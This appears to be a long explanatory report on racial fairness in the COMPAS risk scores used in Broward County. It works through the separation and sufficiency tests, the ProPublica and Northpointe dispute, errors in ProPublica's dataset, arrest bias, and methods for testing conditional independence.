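Applying one statistical test to both criteria makes the argument easier to judge. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, a standard check of conditional independence for yes-or-no data, splits people into strata, compares the groups within each stratum and pools the results. It can test separation by comparing labels among people with the same outcome, and sufficiency by comparing outcomes among people with the same label. The counts below cover the 6,150 black and white defendants in ProPublica's published tables.

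Take the 3,283 people with no new offence. Of these, 1,795 were black and 1,154 had the higher-risk label. If label and race were independent among them, the expected number of black defendants with the label would be

1,795 × 1,154 / 3,283 = 631.0.

The actual number was 805, an excess of 174.0. Chance alone would produce some excess or shortfall, and its variance under the null hypothesis is

(black × white × labelled × not labelled) / [N² (N − 1)] = (1,795 × 1,488 × 1,154 × 2,129) / (3,283² × 3,282) = 185.5.

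The same steps for every stratum give these figures:

| Criterion | Stratum | Count of black defendants | Observed | Expected | Excess | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | No new offence | Higher-risk label | 805 | 631.0 | 174.0 | 185.5 |
| Separation | New offence | Higher-risk label | 1,369 | 1,242.6 | 126.4 | 145.1 |
| Sufficiency | Low score | New offence | 532 | 484.1 | 47.9 | 169.2 |
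| Sufficiency | Higher risk | New offence | 1,369 | 1,345.5 | 23.5 | 144.7 |

The test statistic is the square of the summed excesses divided by the summed variances:

separation: 300.46² / 330.57 = 273.1

sufficiency: 71.44² / 313.91 = 16.3

If the null hypothesis were true, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. Both results are far above that, and the smaller one has a p-value of about 0.00006, so by the usual convention an auditor must reject both separation and sufficiency.

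The Mantel-Haenszel method estimates the size of each departure from conditional independence by pooling the odds ratios of the strata. Write a and b for the numbers of black defendants in a stratum with and without the result in question, c and d for the same numbers of white defendants, and N for the stratum's total. The common odds ratio is the sum of ad/N over the strata, divided by the sum of bc/N. It is 499.4 / 199.0 = 2.51 for separation, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.25 to 2.80, and 351.9 / 280.4 = 1.25 for sufficiency, with an interval of about 1.12 to 1.40. The labels of black and white defendants with the same outcome differ by about 20 percentage points, while the outcomes of those with the same label differ by 4 to 6 points.

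The two departures also point in opposite directions. Black defendants were more likely than white defendants with the same outcome to have the higher-risk label, but they were also more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label. Most of the evidence against sufficiency comes from defendants with low scores, among whom 35% of black and 29% of white defendants reoffended. The difference between the 63% and 59% that Northpointe relied on is borderline significant (p = 0.05).

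Part of the failure of sufficiency is an artefact of using two classes. As Chouldechova points out, a score can mean the same thing for both races at every value and still fail sufficiency when it is split in two, because the groups have different mixtures of scores within each class. The mixtures do differ in the regression sample, where 46% of black defendants labelled higher risk were in the high band, compared with 32% of white defendants. In the counts published by Flores and colleagues, the common odds ratio is 1.30 with two classes and 1.24 with the three bands. It falls to 1.09 in their regression on all ten scores, though age and sex contribute to that last drop. Using a finer score does not fix the failure of separation in the same way. Chouldechova found that both error rates differed between the groups across the range of possible cut-offs.

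Northpointe and ProPublica therefore disagreed about which comparison matters, not about whether race is associated with anything. On the comparison Northpointe preferred, the departure from conditional independence is small.

### A perfectly calibrated score with unequal errors

A score can measure risk accurately and still have very different false positive rates for two groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that everyone has either an 80% or a 20% chance of reoffending. The score always identifies which chance a person has, ignores their group, and labels those with an 80% chance higher risk. Group 1 has 700 people with an 80% chance and 300 with a 20% chance. Group 2 has the reverse.

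| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 560 | 240 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 140 | 60 |
| Low score, reoffended | 60 | 140 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 240 | 560 |
| Base rate | 62% | 38% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 140 / 380 = 37% | 60 / 620 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 60 / 620 = 10% | 140 / 380 = 37% |

Sufficiency holds exactly because the label means an 80% risk in both groups. Separation fails by a wider margin than in Broward. Group 1 has more false positives because it has more people at 80% risk, and one in five of them does not reoffend.

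The example also refutes ProPublica's argument from comparing the share of each group labeled higher risk with the share that reoffended. The score labels 70% of group 1 higher risk although 62% reoffend, and 30% of group 2 although 38% reoffend. The Broward data show the same pattern, with 59% of Black defendants labeled higher risk and 51% reoffending, compared with 35% and 39% of white defendants. In the example, this pattern comes from a score that does not overstate anyone's risk, so the error rates alone cannot establish whether COMPAS did.

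### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

Chouldechova expressed the conflict as an identity. For any yes-or-no label, with base rate p, positive predictive value PPV, false positive rate FPR and false negative rate FNR,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The identity is Bayes' rule rearranged, so it holds for every label and every group. With ProPublica's counts:

| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
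|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

A group's false positive rate depends on its base rate, predictive value and false negative rate (FNR). If two groups have the same predictive value but different base rates, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal. In Broward County, the false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the difference in detection rates (1 − FNR), and 0.85 from the slightly higher predictive value among black defendants. This breakdown is arithmetic and does not establish what caused the disparity, because the base rates themselves depend on whom the police arrest.

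The identity also gives the consequences of each remedy. If the county gave black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, with equal predictive values for both groups, the label would miss about 68% of black reoffenders, compared with 28% in the actual data. If it instead gave black defendants both of the white defendants' error rates, the label would mean a 70% chance of reoffending for a black defendant and a 59% chance for a white one. Chouldechova thought that giving up equal predictive values might be best in some cases.

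COMPAS gives a ten-point score and not just a label, and a more general theorem covers scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that are meant as probabilities and set out three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group with a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
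- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration is sufficiency plus the requirement that the score equal the actual rate. The two balance conditions are weaker than separation because they constrain only average scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

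A few lines of algebra are enough to see why. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it, each the same in both groups. In a group with base rate p, the overall average score is px + (1 − p)y. Calibration makes that average equal to p. Rearranging gives

p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.

If y and 1 − x are not zero, this equation fixes p, so both groups must have the same base rate. The only exception is y = 0 and x = 1, when everyone who will reoffend has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

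Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem. A score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Neither was true in Broward, where the base rates were 51% and 39% and the AUC was about 0.7. The theorem applies to any risk estimates, including those a judge makes by intuition.

Northpointe was right that a gap in error rates follows from predictive parity and unequal base rates. But this does not prove that the gap was harmless, or that it had to be exactly this size. A more accurate score could have had lower error rates for everybody.

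### Reverse regression and noisy controls

Northpointe's complaint about reverse regression goes back to a dispute among economists over pay. The usual regression of pay on qualifications and sex compares the pay of equally qualified men and women. Some statisticians proposed the reverse, regressing qualifications on pay and sex, which compares the qualifications of equally paid men and women. Hull (2015), in *14.662 Recitation 10*, teaching notes on the economist Arthur Goldberger's work, points out that men who earn more than equally qualified women are sure to be less qualified than equally paid women only if the relationship between pay and qualifications is exact. With noisy data, men can be both better paid than equally qualified women and better qualified than equally paid women.

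Suppose an employer pays everyone their qualification score plus some luck, regardless of sex. Men average 60 on qualifications and women average 50. Within each sex, qualifications and luck follow bell curves with the same spread, and luck averages zero. A man paid 60 is at the average for men, so his expected qualification is 60. A woman paid 60 is 10 above the average for women, and on average half of that is luck, so her expected qualification is 55. Because men are on average five points better qualified than women on the same pay, the reverse regression wrongly indicates that the employer favours women.

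The ordinary regression can fail in the same way. Suppose the employer sees each person's true productivity and pays exactly that, while the researcher has only a noisy record of it. Among people with a recorded productivity of 60, the men's true productivity averages 60 and the women's averages 55. The men therefore earn more, and the researcher wrongly reports discrimination against women. *Wage discrimination*, an article that defends reverse regression, therefore treats choosing a method as choosing assumptions about how employers set wages and what makes up the unexplained part of pay.

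Economists debated this point at length in the early 1980s. Northpointe cited Greene's *Reverse Regression* (1984), and the fullest treatment is Goldberger's *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (1984). Goldberger also suggested a way to check the assumptions behind reverse regression. In *Employment Discrimination* (1984), Green and Ferber applied this check to faculty salaries at a large university and obtained 11 estimates of discrimination that were statistically inconsistent with one another. They concluded that reverse regression does not give an unbiased estimate.

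ProPublica's model has the same structure as the regression of qualifications on pay, because it uses the later outcome as a noisy control for risk. In the invented example above, among people who did not reoffend, the average risk beforehand was 42% in group 1 and 26% in group 2. A logistic regression of the label on group and outcome would give a group odds ratio of 5.4, even though the label was constructed to depend only on risk.

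Noise in the outcome can produce a residual race effect in ProPublica's model only if black and white defendants who matched on the model's other controls still differed in risk. They may have, especially because the model measured age so roughly. So an unbiased score could have produced ProPublica's odds ratio of 1.61, but the algebra doesn't show that one did. Flores and colleagues went too far when they suggested that the reporters had simply confused their dependent and independent variables, because testing whether similar people get similar scores requires the score to be the dependent variable.

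The noise argument also counts against Northpointe. Suppose each defendant has a true propensity to offend, which is higher on average among black defendants (as the arrest figures suggest, if they can be trusted), and the questionnaire measures it imperfectly. If the errors were unrelated to race, black defendants would reoffend more often than white defendants with the same score, just as the men with a record of 60 were more productive than the women. Flores and colleagues found almost no such difference. On these assumptions, black defendants must have had higher scores on average than white defendants with the same true propensity. A well-calibrated score based on incomplete information pulls each person towards the average for people with similar records, which disadvantages low-risk members of a high-rate group the most.

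### The case for each criterion

Supporters of sufficiency argue that a score should indicate the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race, a judge would have a clear incentive to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's race. If it indicates the same risk for every race, the judge can apply one standard to everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, if the aim is to prevent as much violent crime as possible for a given number of detentions, the best rule detains everyone above one risk threshold regardless of race. The best rule with equal false positive rates generally needs a separate threshold for each race, so a black defendant and a white defendant with the same risk can receive different decisions.

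They estimated the cost in Broward with their own risk model, built from ProPublica's data without race, and rules that each detain 30% of defendants. Compared with a single threshold:

| Requirement | Detainees who are relatively low-risk | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates given number of priors | 10% | 4% |

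The single threshold would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The calculation assumes that every detention does the same harm, that recorded arrests measure violent crime accurately, and that long-run effects do not matter. Someone who thinks that jailing a harmless person does more damage in a heavily policed neighbourhood would not accept the 7% as a full account of the tradeoff.

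A score can also satisfy sufficiency while ignoring differences between individuals. In the invented example, a designer could give everyone in group 1 a score of 62%, the group's average risk, and the score would still be perfectly calibrated. But with a threshold of 50%, everyone in group 1 would count as higher risk, including the 300 people whose actual risk was 20%.

Separation speaks to the people who bear the mistakes. A defendant who would not have reoffended gains nothing from knowing that the label has the same predictive value for both races. In the words of Kleinberg and colleagues, the non-reoffenders in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova made the harm concrete with a simple policy in which higher-risk defendants receive a maximum penalty and everyone else a minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average racial gap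 in penalties is then

(maximum − minimum) × (false positive rate of black defendants − false positive rate of white defendants).

If defendants labeled high-risk were jailed for 100 days and the rest not at all, black non-reoffenders in Broward would serve 45 days on average and white non-reoffenders 23. Chouldechova also simulated sentences for the Broward defendants, using ranges adapted from Pennsylvania's guidelines. Black defendants received longer simulated sentences on average than white defendants at every charge level except the most serious, which had few cases. This was true both for those who reoffended and for those who did not.

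Equalising error rates can fail to help anyone, though. In the invented example, a county could equalise the false positive rates by randomly picking about 210 of the 700 low-risk people in group 2 and labelling them higher risk. Separation on false positives would then hold, but the change would harm those people for no reason and help nobody in group 1. To help group 1, the county would have to remove the label from people whose risk really is 80%, which may or may not be worth doing.

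How much separation matters depends on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova limited her analysis to uses where a high score leads to a harsher penalty, and noted that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help. If a high score led to drug treatment or housing, a false positive would do the defendant little harm and a false negative might do a good deal, so the higher false negative rate among white defendants would be more worrying. Broward County, however, used the scores mainly to decide whom to keep in jail before trial.

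## How far can the Broward County data be trusted?

Most of the figures on both sides of the dispute come from ProPublica's two-year file of 7,214 people. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* that 998 of these people should not have been in it. All 998 had reoffended, so the file overstates how often defendants in Broward County reoffended. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the error when they reanalysed the data.

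### The 998 extra reoffenders

ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so people screened after 1 April 2014 had less than two full years of records and should be left out of a two-year file. But ProPublica required two years out of custody only for people who had not reoffended. Someone screened in September 2014 who committed a new offence in 2015 would therefore stay in the file as a reoffender, while someone screened the same month who did not reoffend would be dropped.

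Barenstein found the error by counting people by screening week. The counts of non-reoffenders stop at the beginning of April 2014, while those of reoffenders continue to the end of December. Between 35% and 38% of the people screened in each quarter before the cut-off had reoffended, compared with all of those screened in the second half of 2014.

Removing everyone screened after 1 April 2014 leaves all 3,963 non-reoffenders but cuts the number of reoffenders from 3,251 to 2,253. The two-year recidivism rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. As a check, Barenstein drew a survival curve, which follows each person for as long as the records allow. It gives a two-year rate of 34% for the full set of 10,331 people. ProPublica's own survival model used nearly all of that set, so the error did not affect it.

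These are the values by race, calculated from Barenstein's counts:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Reoffending rate, low scores | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
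| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The false positive rate stays the same because the correction removes only reoffenders. The false negative rate barely changes because 62% of the reoffenders it removes were labeled higher-risk, compared with 63% of those who belonged in the file.

The correction undermines ProPublica's argument that mistakes about white defendants were more often wrongly low labels. In the corrected counts, 679 white defendants were labeled high risk and 644 reoffended, with 349 wrongly high labels and 314 wrongly low ones. The correction also weakens Northpointe's claim that the label was similarly accurate for both races. The label matched the outcome for 67% of white and 64% of black defendants in the original file, compared with 69% and 62% in the corrected file.

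### What the error does to each independence test

ProPublica's rule selected people partly by their outcome. Medical researchers often do this deliberately in case-control studies, which recruit far more sick people than a random sample would contain, and the statistics of such studies are well understood.

Having too many reoffenders in the data does not affect separation as long as the extra ones resemble the rest. Correcting the counts raises the common odds ratio for separation from 2.51 to 2.58.

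For sufficiency, every rate in the comparison changes. Suppose the file holds k reoffenders for each one that belongs there, whatever their race and score. Then

recorded odds of reoffending given S and A = k × true odds given S and A,

with k = 3,251 / 2,253 = 1.44. If the true odds are equal for both races, the recorded odds are equal too, so a uniform surplus can neither create nor hide a violation. It also leaves odds ratios intact. Percentages do change, and a score can no longer pass or fail as a calibrated probability, because the rates to compare it with are wrong.

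The surplus differed slightly by race: k was 1.41 for black defendants and 1.50 for white defendants, which narrowed the recorded racial gap in reoffending at each score level. The correction widens the gap in positive predictive value from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points and lowers its p-value from 0.05 to about 0.008, even though the sample is smaller. The common odds ratio for sufficiency rises from 1.25 to 1.32, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.17 to 1.50. If the same shift applied to the regression by Flores and colleagues, their odds ratio of 1.09 would become roughly 1.15. Northpointe's evidence of equal predictive values is therefore weaker than it looked in 2016. This does not help ProPublica, because among defendants with the label, black defendants still reoffended more often than white defendants.

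Conditional statistical parity does not involve the outcome, so an auditor who tests it has no reason to drop anyone for lack of follow-up and can use nearly all of the 11,757 people assessed before trial. Using the two-year file instead does little harm. Its surplus of reoffenders, who tend to have higher scores, raises the share of people with the label in both groups, but the black-white gap is 24.0 points in the original file and 24.7 in the corrected one.

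ProPublica's regression used a smaller sample with the same surplus of reoffenders. According to ProPublica, 2,809 of the 6,172 people in that sample, or 45.5%, had reoffended. The regression controls for reoffending, so the surplus should have little effect on the race coefficient.

### Wrong matches and missing facts

ProPublica matched people by name and date of birth, as researchers at Florida State University had done in a 2010 validation study for the county. Misspelt names and wrong dates led to some false matches. When ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases, it found an error rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 points. At that rate, the two-year file would contain errors for about 270 people.

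If each false match replaced a defendant's outcome with that of a random defendant of the same race, the positive predictive values would move by less than one point. Errors of this size could matter more if they were concentrated in one racial group, but ProPublica did not report error rates by race. Barenstein also counted 688 people with more than one screening date. ProPublica kept one date for each, but he did not trace the rule it used to choose them.

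The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* points out that the charges come from Broward County alone. A defendant later arrested only in Miami therefore counts as a non-reoffender, and a conviction in Georgia does not appear among a defendant's priors. Barenstein mentions other researchers who suspected that criminal history was missing for people with high scores, no recorded priors and a non-violent charge.

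The file also lacks the answers to the 137 questions on the questionnaire, though it contains age, sex, race, charges, custody records and scores. Just before publication, Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and whether a defendant had a job. If black and white defendants with the same age and record differ in employment, their scores can differ for that reason, and an auditor with only this file cannot separate that effect from any other.

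The race data come from the sheriff's office, and according to the datasheet it is unclear whether defendants reported their own race or officers assigned it. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) criticises the categories for treating Hispanic as a race and not an ethnicity. It cites a study of other criminal justice data in which officers' racial designations were inconsistent for everyone except people designated as black. Random errors of this kind would mix the groups and make a gap between them look smaller than it is, while systematic errors could make it look larger. ProPublica found that Hispanic defendants had lower odds of a higher-risk label than comparable white defendants, so if officers recorded some Hispanic people as white, the data would show white defendants receiving that label less often than they did.

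### Time in custody

The requirement of two years out of custody exists because a person in jail has little opportunity to commit a recorded new offence. Barenstein's calculations suggest that it excluded about one in ten of the non-reoffenders screened in 2013, and nearly three in ten of those screened just before the cut-off.

This exclusion may bias the test of separation in a way that the 998 extra reoffenders do not. The county used the scores to decide whom to detain, so the missing people probably had higher scores than the non-reoffenders who remained in the data. If so, the published false positive rates are too low.

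To bound the effect roughly, suppose ProPublica dropped a tenth of the non-reoffenders of each race. If all the missing people had the label, the false positive rates would be 50% for black and 31% for white defendants. If none of them did, the rates would be 40% and 21%. The combination least favourable to ProPublica, 40% against 31%, still leaves a gap of nine percentage points.

Detention can also change the outcome that the score is meant to predict. Barenstein cites Cowgill's finding that longer detention before trial affects whether defendants reoffend. Sufficiency in Broward therefore concerns the rate of new offences after judges had acted on the scores, not the rate that would have occurred without them. An auditor would want to adjust for this, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, reports that the file does not clearly show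 whether the court detained or released each defendant before trial.

Bao and colleagues object to the two-year window because a pretrial assessment applies only until the case closes, and an arrest after that calls for a new assessment. This criticism is fair when the data are used to test pretrial decisions, but weaker when they are used to test Northpointe's claims, since the company promised a two-year prediction in its guide.

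### Arrests as a measure of offending

The outcome Y records arrests and charges, not crimes. This would distort a comparison between races only slightly if police caught the same share of offenders of each race. If they do not, the tests can give the wrong answer, and the direction of the error depends on which race's offenders are more likely to avoid arrest.

The table below adjusts the corrected counts as if police had missed one in five reoffenders of one race. The adjustment assumes that police arrested nobody wrongly and that the missed reoffenders had the same mix of labels as those arrested.

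| Assumption | Base rate (black / white) | Positive predictive value (black / white) | False positive rate (black / white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police caught every reoffender | 43% / 30% | 55% / 49% | 45% / 23% |
| Police missed a fifth of white reoffenders | 43% / 38% | 55% / 61% | 45% / 20% |
| Police missed a fifth of black reoffenders | 54% / 30% | 68% / 49% | 39% / 23% |

If white offenders escape arrest more often than black offenders, the recorded data hide unfairness to black defendants. White defendants labeled high-risk are then more likely to reoffend than black defendants with the same label, the reverse of the recorded result. The true gap in false positives is also wider than the recorded one, because some white defendants counted as false positives had in fact reoffended. If black offenders escape arrest more often, the recorded data exaggerate the gap in false positives and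 understate how much more likely black defendants labeled high-risk are to reoffend than white defendants with that label.

A modest difference in policing would be enough to change the conclusion about sufficiency. If black reoffenders with the label were 12% more likely to be caught than white ones, the true reoffending rates of black and white defendants with the label would be equal. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) similarly finds that a small racial gap in the likelihood of arrest could fully account for the miscalibration in a sentencing commission's data. Its reanalysis of the Broward data shows that disparities could be worse when measured by offending than by arrest, even if both races offend at the same rate.

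Its method makes few assumptions about who gets caught, so its bounds are fairly wide. Tighter bounds require stronger assumptions. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) repeats the analysis on COMPAS data, assuming that everyone with a recorded offence did offend, and warns that unrealistic assumptions can give analysts a false sense of security.

The evidence on racial differences in arrest rates varies by type of offence. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined violent incidents known to police in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. They kept cases with one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white, leaving almost 3.5 million incidents, mostly simple assaults. Within states, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For assault and robbery, they generally arrested white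 offenders at higher rates.

Much of that difference arose because arrest rates were lower in jurisdictions with larger shares of black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may devote fewer resources to less serious violent crimes against black victims, and that black communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less with police. When they adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the sign of the race coefficient depended on which crimes they included, so their regressions do not establish a single effect of race.

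Drug offences and drunk driving show the opposite pattern. Police usually discover these offences through patrols and stops rather than victims' reports. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) compared Americans' self-reported offences with their self-reported arrests. Black and Hispanic men who had committed these offences were more likely than white men to have been arrested.

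The direction of the bias may therefore differ between the two COMPAS scores. Most new offences in the Broward file were not violent, and the general outcome included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence, according to ProPublica. Heavier policing of black defendants is the more plausible distortion of that outcome, so audits that rely on the outcome probably understate unfairness to them. For the violence score, the evidence from the 16 states suggests either the opposite bias or no clear direction. Florida was not among those states, and arrest rates varied greatly from place to place, so neither inference is secure for Broward.

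### Arrests in the criminal record

Unequal policing also affects X, because the priors count depends on past arrests. Suppose two defendants each have three priors, but police are twice as likely to catch the first for any given offence. The first has probably committed about half as many crimes as the second. A score that rates them equally would still pass a test that holds priors fixed, despite this difference in their histories.

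Zilka and colleagues estimated how large this effect could be, using records from Harris County, Texas. They calculated four risk scores for 10,000 people from published formulas, but could not include COMPAS, because its formula is secret. When they matched people on age, sex and arrests, black people scored higher than white people by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points of the scale.

They then estimated how many crimes each group had committed by dividing its arrests by its arrest rate, so 10 arrests at a rate of 5% would imply 200 crimes. They distributed the undetected crimes at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests, and matched people again on all crimes. The black-white gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points.

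The gap grew largely because the four tools score arrests and the simulation assumes that black people are arrested more often per crime for several types of offence. The study's main contribution is its estimate of the size of this effect, which stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed how they distributed the crimes. The main weakness is that they applied national survey rates to one county. For Hispanic people the gap did not grow consistently, and the estimates were unstable.

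### Use as a benchmark

Computer scientists soon adopted ProPublica's file as a benchmark for comparing new methods. Bao and colleagues argue that it is unfit for this purpose. Their objections include the differing follow-up periods that Barenstein found, the arbitrary cut-off for "higher risk", and the possibility that detention narrowed the range of scores. A method that equalises error rates on recorded arrests may not equalise them on actual offending, so a better result on the benchmark need not mean a fairer system.

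They also blame the way computer science conferences work. Researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment reviewers have asked for, so they tend to use free data that already has a race column. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, later authors risk rejection if they leave it out. Some papers have treated "high risk" as the result a defendant would want, because the file codes it as the positive class.

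Bao and colleagues advise researchers who only want to illustrate a new method to use well-designed simulations. Their criticism is not aimed at studies of a particular risk tool and its data, so it does not rule out using the Broward file to audit COMPAS. Such an audit must still deal with the file's errors.

Some researchers have accepted the criticism and used the data anyway. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) includes COMPAS results "only as a technical comparison" with earlier work, and warns that the data contain no reliable ground truth. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) and *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) both follow ProPublica's filtering procedure. The latter also describes the data as COMPAS's training data, although ProPublica assembled them after the county had scored the defendants.

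According to the datasheet, ProPublica has not updated its data since 2017, two years before Barenstein published his correction. Anyone who downloads the two-year file from ProPublica's GitHub page therefore still gets the 998 extra reoffenders and has to remove them. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses data from that page to study how race, sex and age affect the score. Because its outcome is the score and not reoffending, the extra reoffenders could affect its results only by changing the mix of defendants. A study that trains a model to predict reoffending from the same file would learn a base rate almost nine percentage points too high.

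## How is the test carried out, and how often is its verdict wrong?

In real records, few people match exactly on every covariate in X, and each added covariate makes matches rarer. Sixty ages, twenty counts of prior offences, two sexes and two charge degrees make 4,800 combinations, almost one for each of the 5,278 black and white defendants in ProPublica's regression sample. Many of those combinations contain people of only one race, so an auditor can't use them to measure a racial gap.

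A practical test therefore has to pool data from people who are similar but not identical, and how it pools them determines when it errs. A false alarm occurs when the test rejects conditional independence that actually holds. By convention, auditors accept this error in at most 5% of such cases. The test can also miss a real violation, and the probability that it detects a given violation is called its power.

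### Residuals

Logistic regression assumes a straight-line formula for the log-odds, so data on people with one prior and ten priors help estimate the expected label of someone with five. If the true relationship is curved, the race coefficient can partly reflect that curvature.

Residual methods allow relationships of any shape. The auditor predicts the score from the covariates with whatever method predicts best, and separately predicts the protected attribute from the same covariates. The auditor then subtracts each prediction from the actual value, which leaves two residuals per person. If the score and the protected attribute are conditionally independent given the covariates, and the predictions are good, the two residuals are uncorrelated.

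Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, built a test on this idea. The auditor multiplies each person's two residuals and calculates

T = √n × (average product) / (standard deviation of the products),

where n is the number of people. Under conditional independence, T approximately follows the standard bell curve in large samples, so it falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

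In this invented example with eight defendants, A is 1 for black defendants and 0 for white defendants. Priors are the only covariate, so the best prediction is the average among defendants with the same number of priors.

| Priors | A | Predicted A | Residual of A | Score | Predicted score | Residual of score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
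| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 5 | 6 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 1.50 |

The products average 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.61, so T = 2.83 × 0.5 / 0.61 = 2.31, with a p-value of 0.02. The effect size, from the same table, is the sum of the products (4.0) divided by the sum of the squared residuals of A (1.5), which gives an adjusted gap of 2.7 points. The raw gap is 4 points, so priors account for about a third of it.

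The generalised covariance measure detects only some violations of conditional independence. For a two-valued attribute, the average product of the residuals estimates a weighted average of the racial gap across all values of X, with the most weight where the two groups are evenly mixed. Opposite gaps at different ages can therefore cancel. The test would also miss a difference in the spread of scores between two groups with the same average score.

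The test can be extended to look for any relationship between the residuals, not just correlation, but Shah and Peters show that this can produce false alarms. Suppose scores vary most at the ages where the two races are most evenly mixed. Both residuals then tend to be large at those ages, so their sizes are related even if race makes no difference to anyone's score. In a simulation with this kind of uneven variation, the extended test rejected conditional independence too often.

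### Kernels and mutual information

Kernel tests look for more general kinds of dependence by comparing pairs of people. A kernel is a function that turns the difference between two people into a similarity, usually

similarity = exp(−difference² / 2σ²).

If σ is 10 years, two people of the same age have a similarity of 1, two people 10 years apart have 0.61, and two people 30 years apart have 0.01. The auditor calculates three similarities for every pair, one each for the covariates, the protected attribute and the score.

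The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) then removes from the last two sets of similarities whatever the covariates can predict. The test statistic is large if pairs who are still alike in race also tend to be alike in score. The test can detect a difference in spread, or a gap that reverses with age, but its results depend on the choice of kernel and on how strongly the auditor smooths the predictions.

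Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much knowing A helps to predict S once X is known:

I(S; A | X) = average of log [P(S, A | X) / (P(S | X) × P(A | X))].

Conditional mutual information is zero exactly when conditional independence holds. Suppose that at every value of X half the defendants are black, and that 60% of black and 40% of white defendants have the higher-risk label. It is then 0.029 bits out of a possible 1 bit, so a 20-point gap is a small number on this scale. Estimating it from data is difficult because the formula needs probabilities at each value of X, where there may be one person or none. A common solution is to estimate these probabilities from each person's nearest neighbours.

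### Redrawing the protected attribute

All these methods produce a statistic, and the auditor needs to know how large it would be by chance. The conditional randomization test answers this by simulation:

1. Calculate the statistic from the real data.
2. Estimate P(A | X), the probability of belonging to each group given the covariates.
3. Give every person a new, artificial A drawn from those probabilities, leaving X and S as they are.
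4. Calculate the statistic again, and repeat many times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of artificial datasets with a statistic at least as large as the real one.

The artificial A is related to X as the real A is, but it cannot have influenced the score. If P(A | X) is exactly right, the test controls the false alarm rate at any sample size and with any statistic. An experimenter who assigns a treatment at random knows this probability, but an auditor has to estimate it because race is not randomly assigned.

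A similar test shuffles the real values of A. In the example of eight defendants, the one black defendant with no priors could have been any of the four people with no priors, and the one white defendant with three priors could have been any of the four with three. That makes 16 equally likely arrangements, and the real one gives the largest average product, so the p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. The bell curve gave 0.02, which shows that the approximation is unreliable for so few people.

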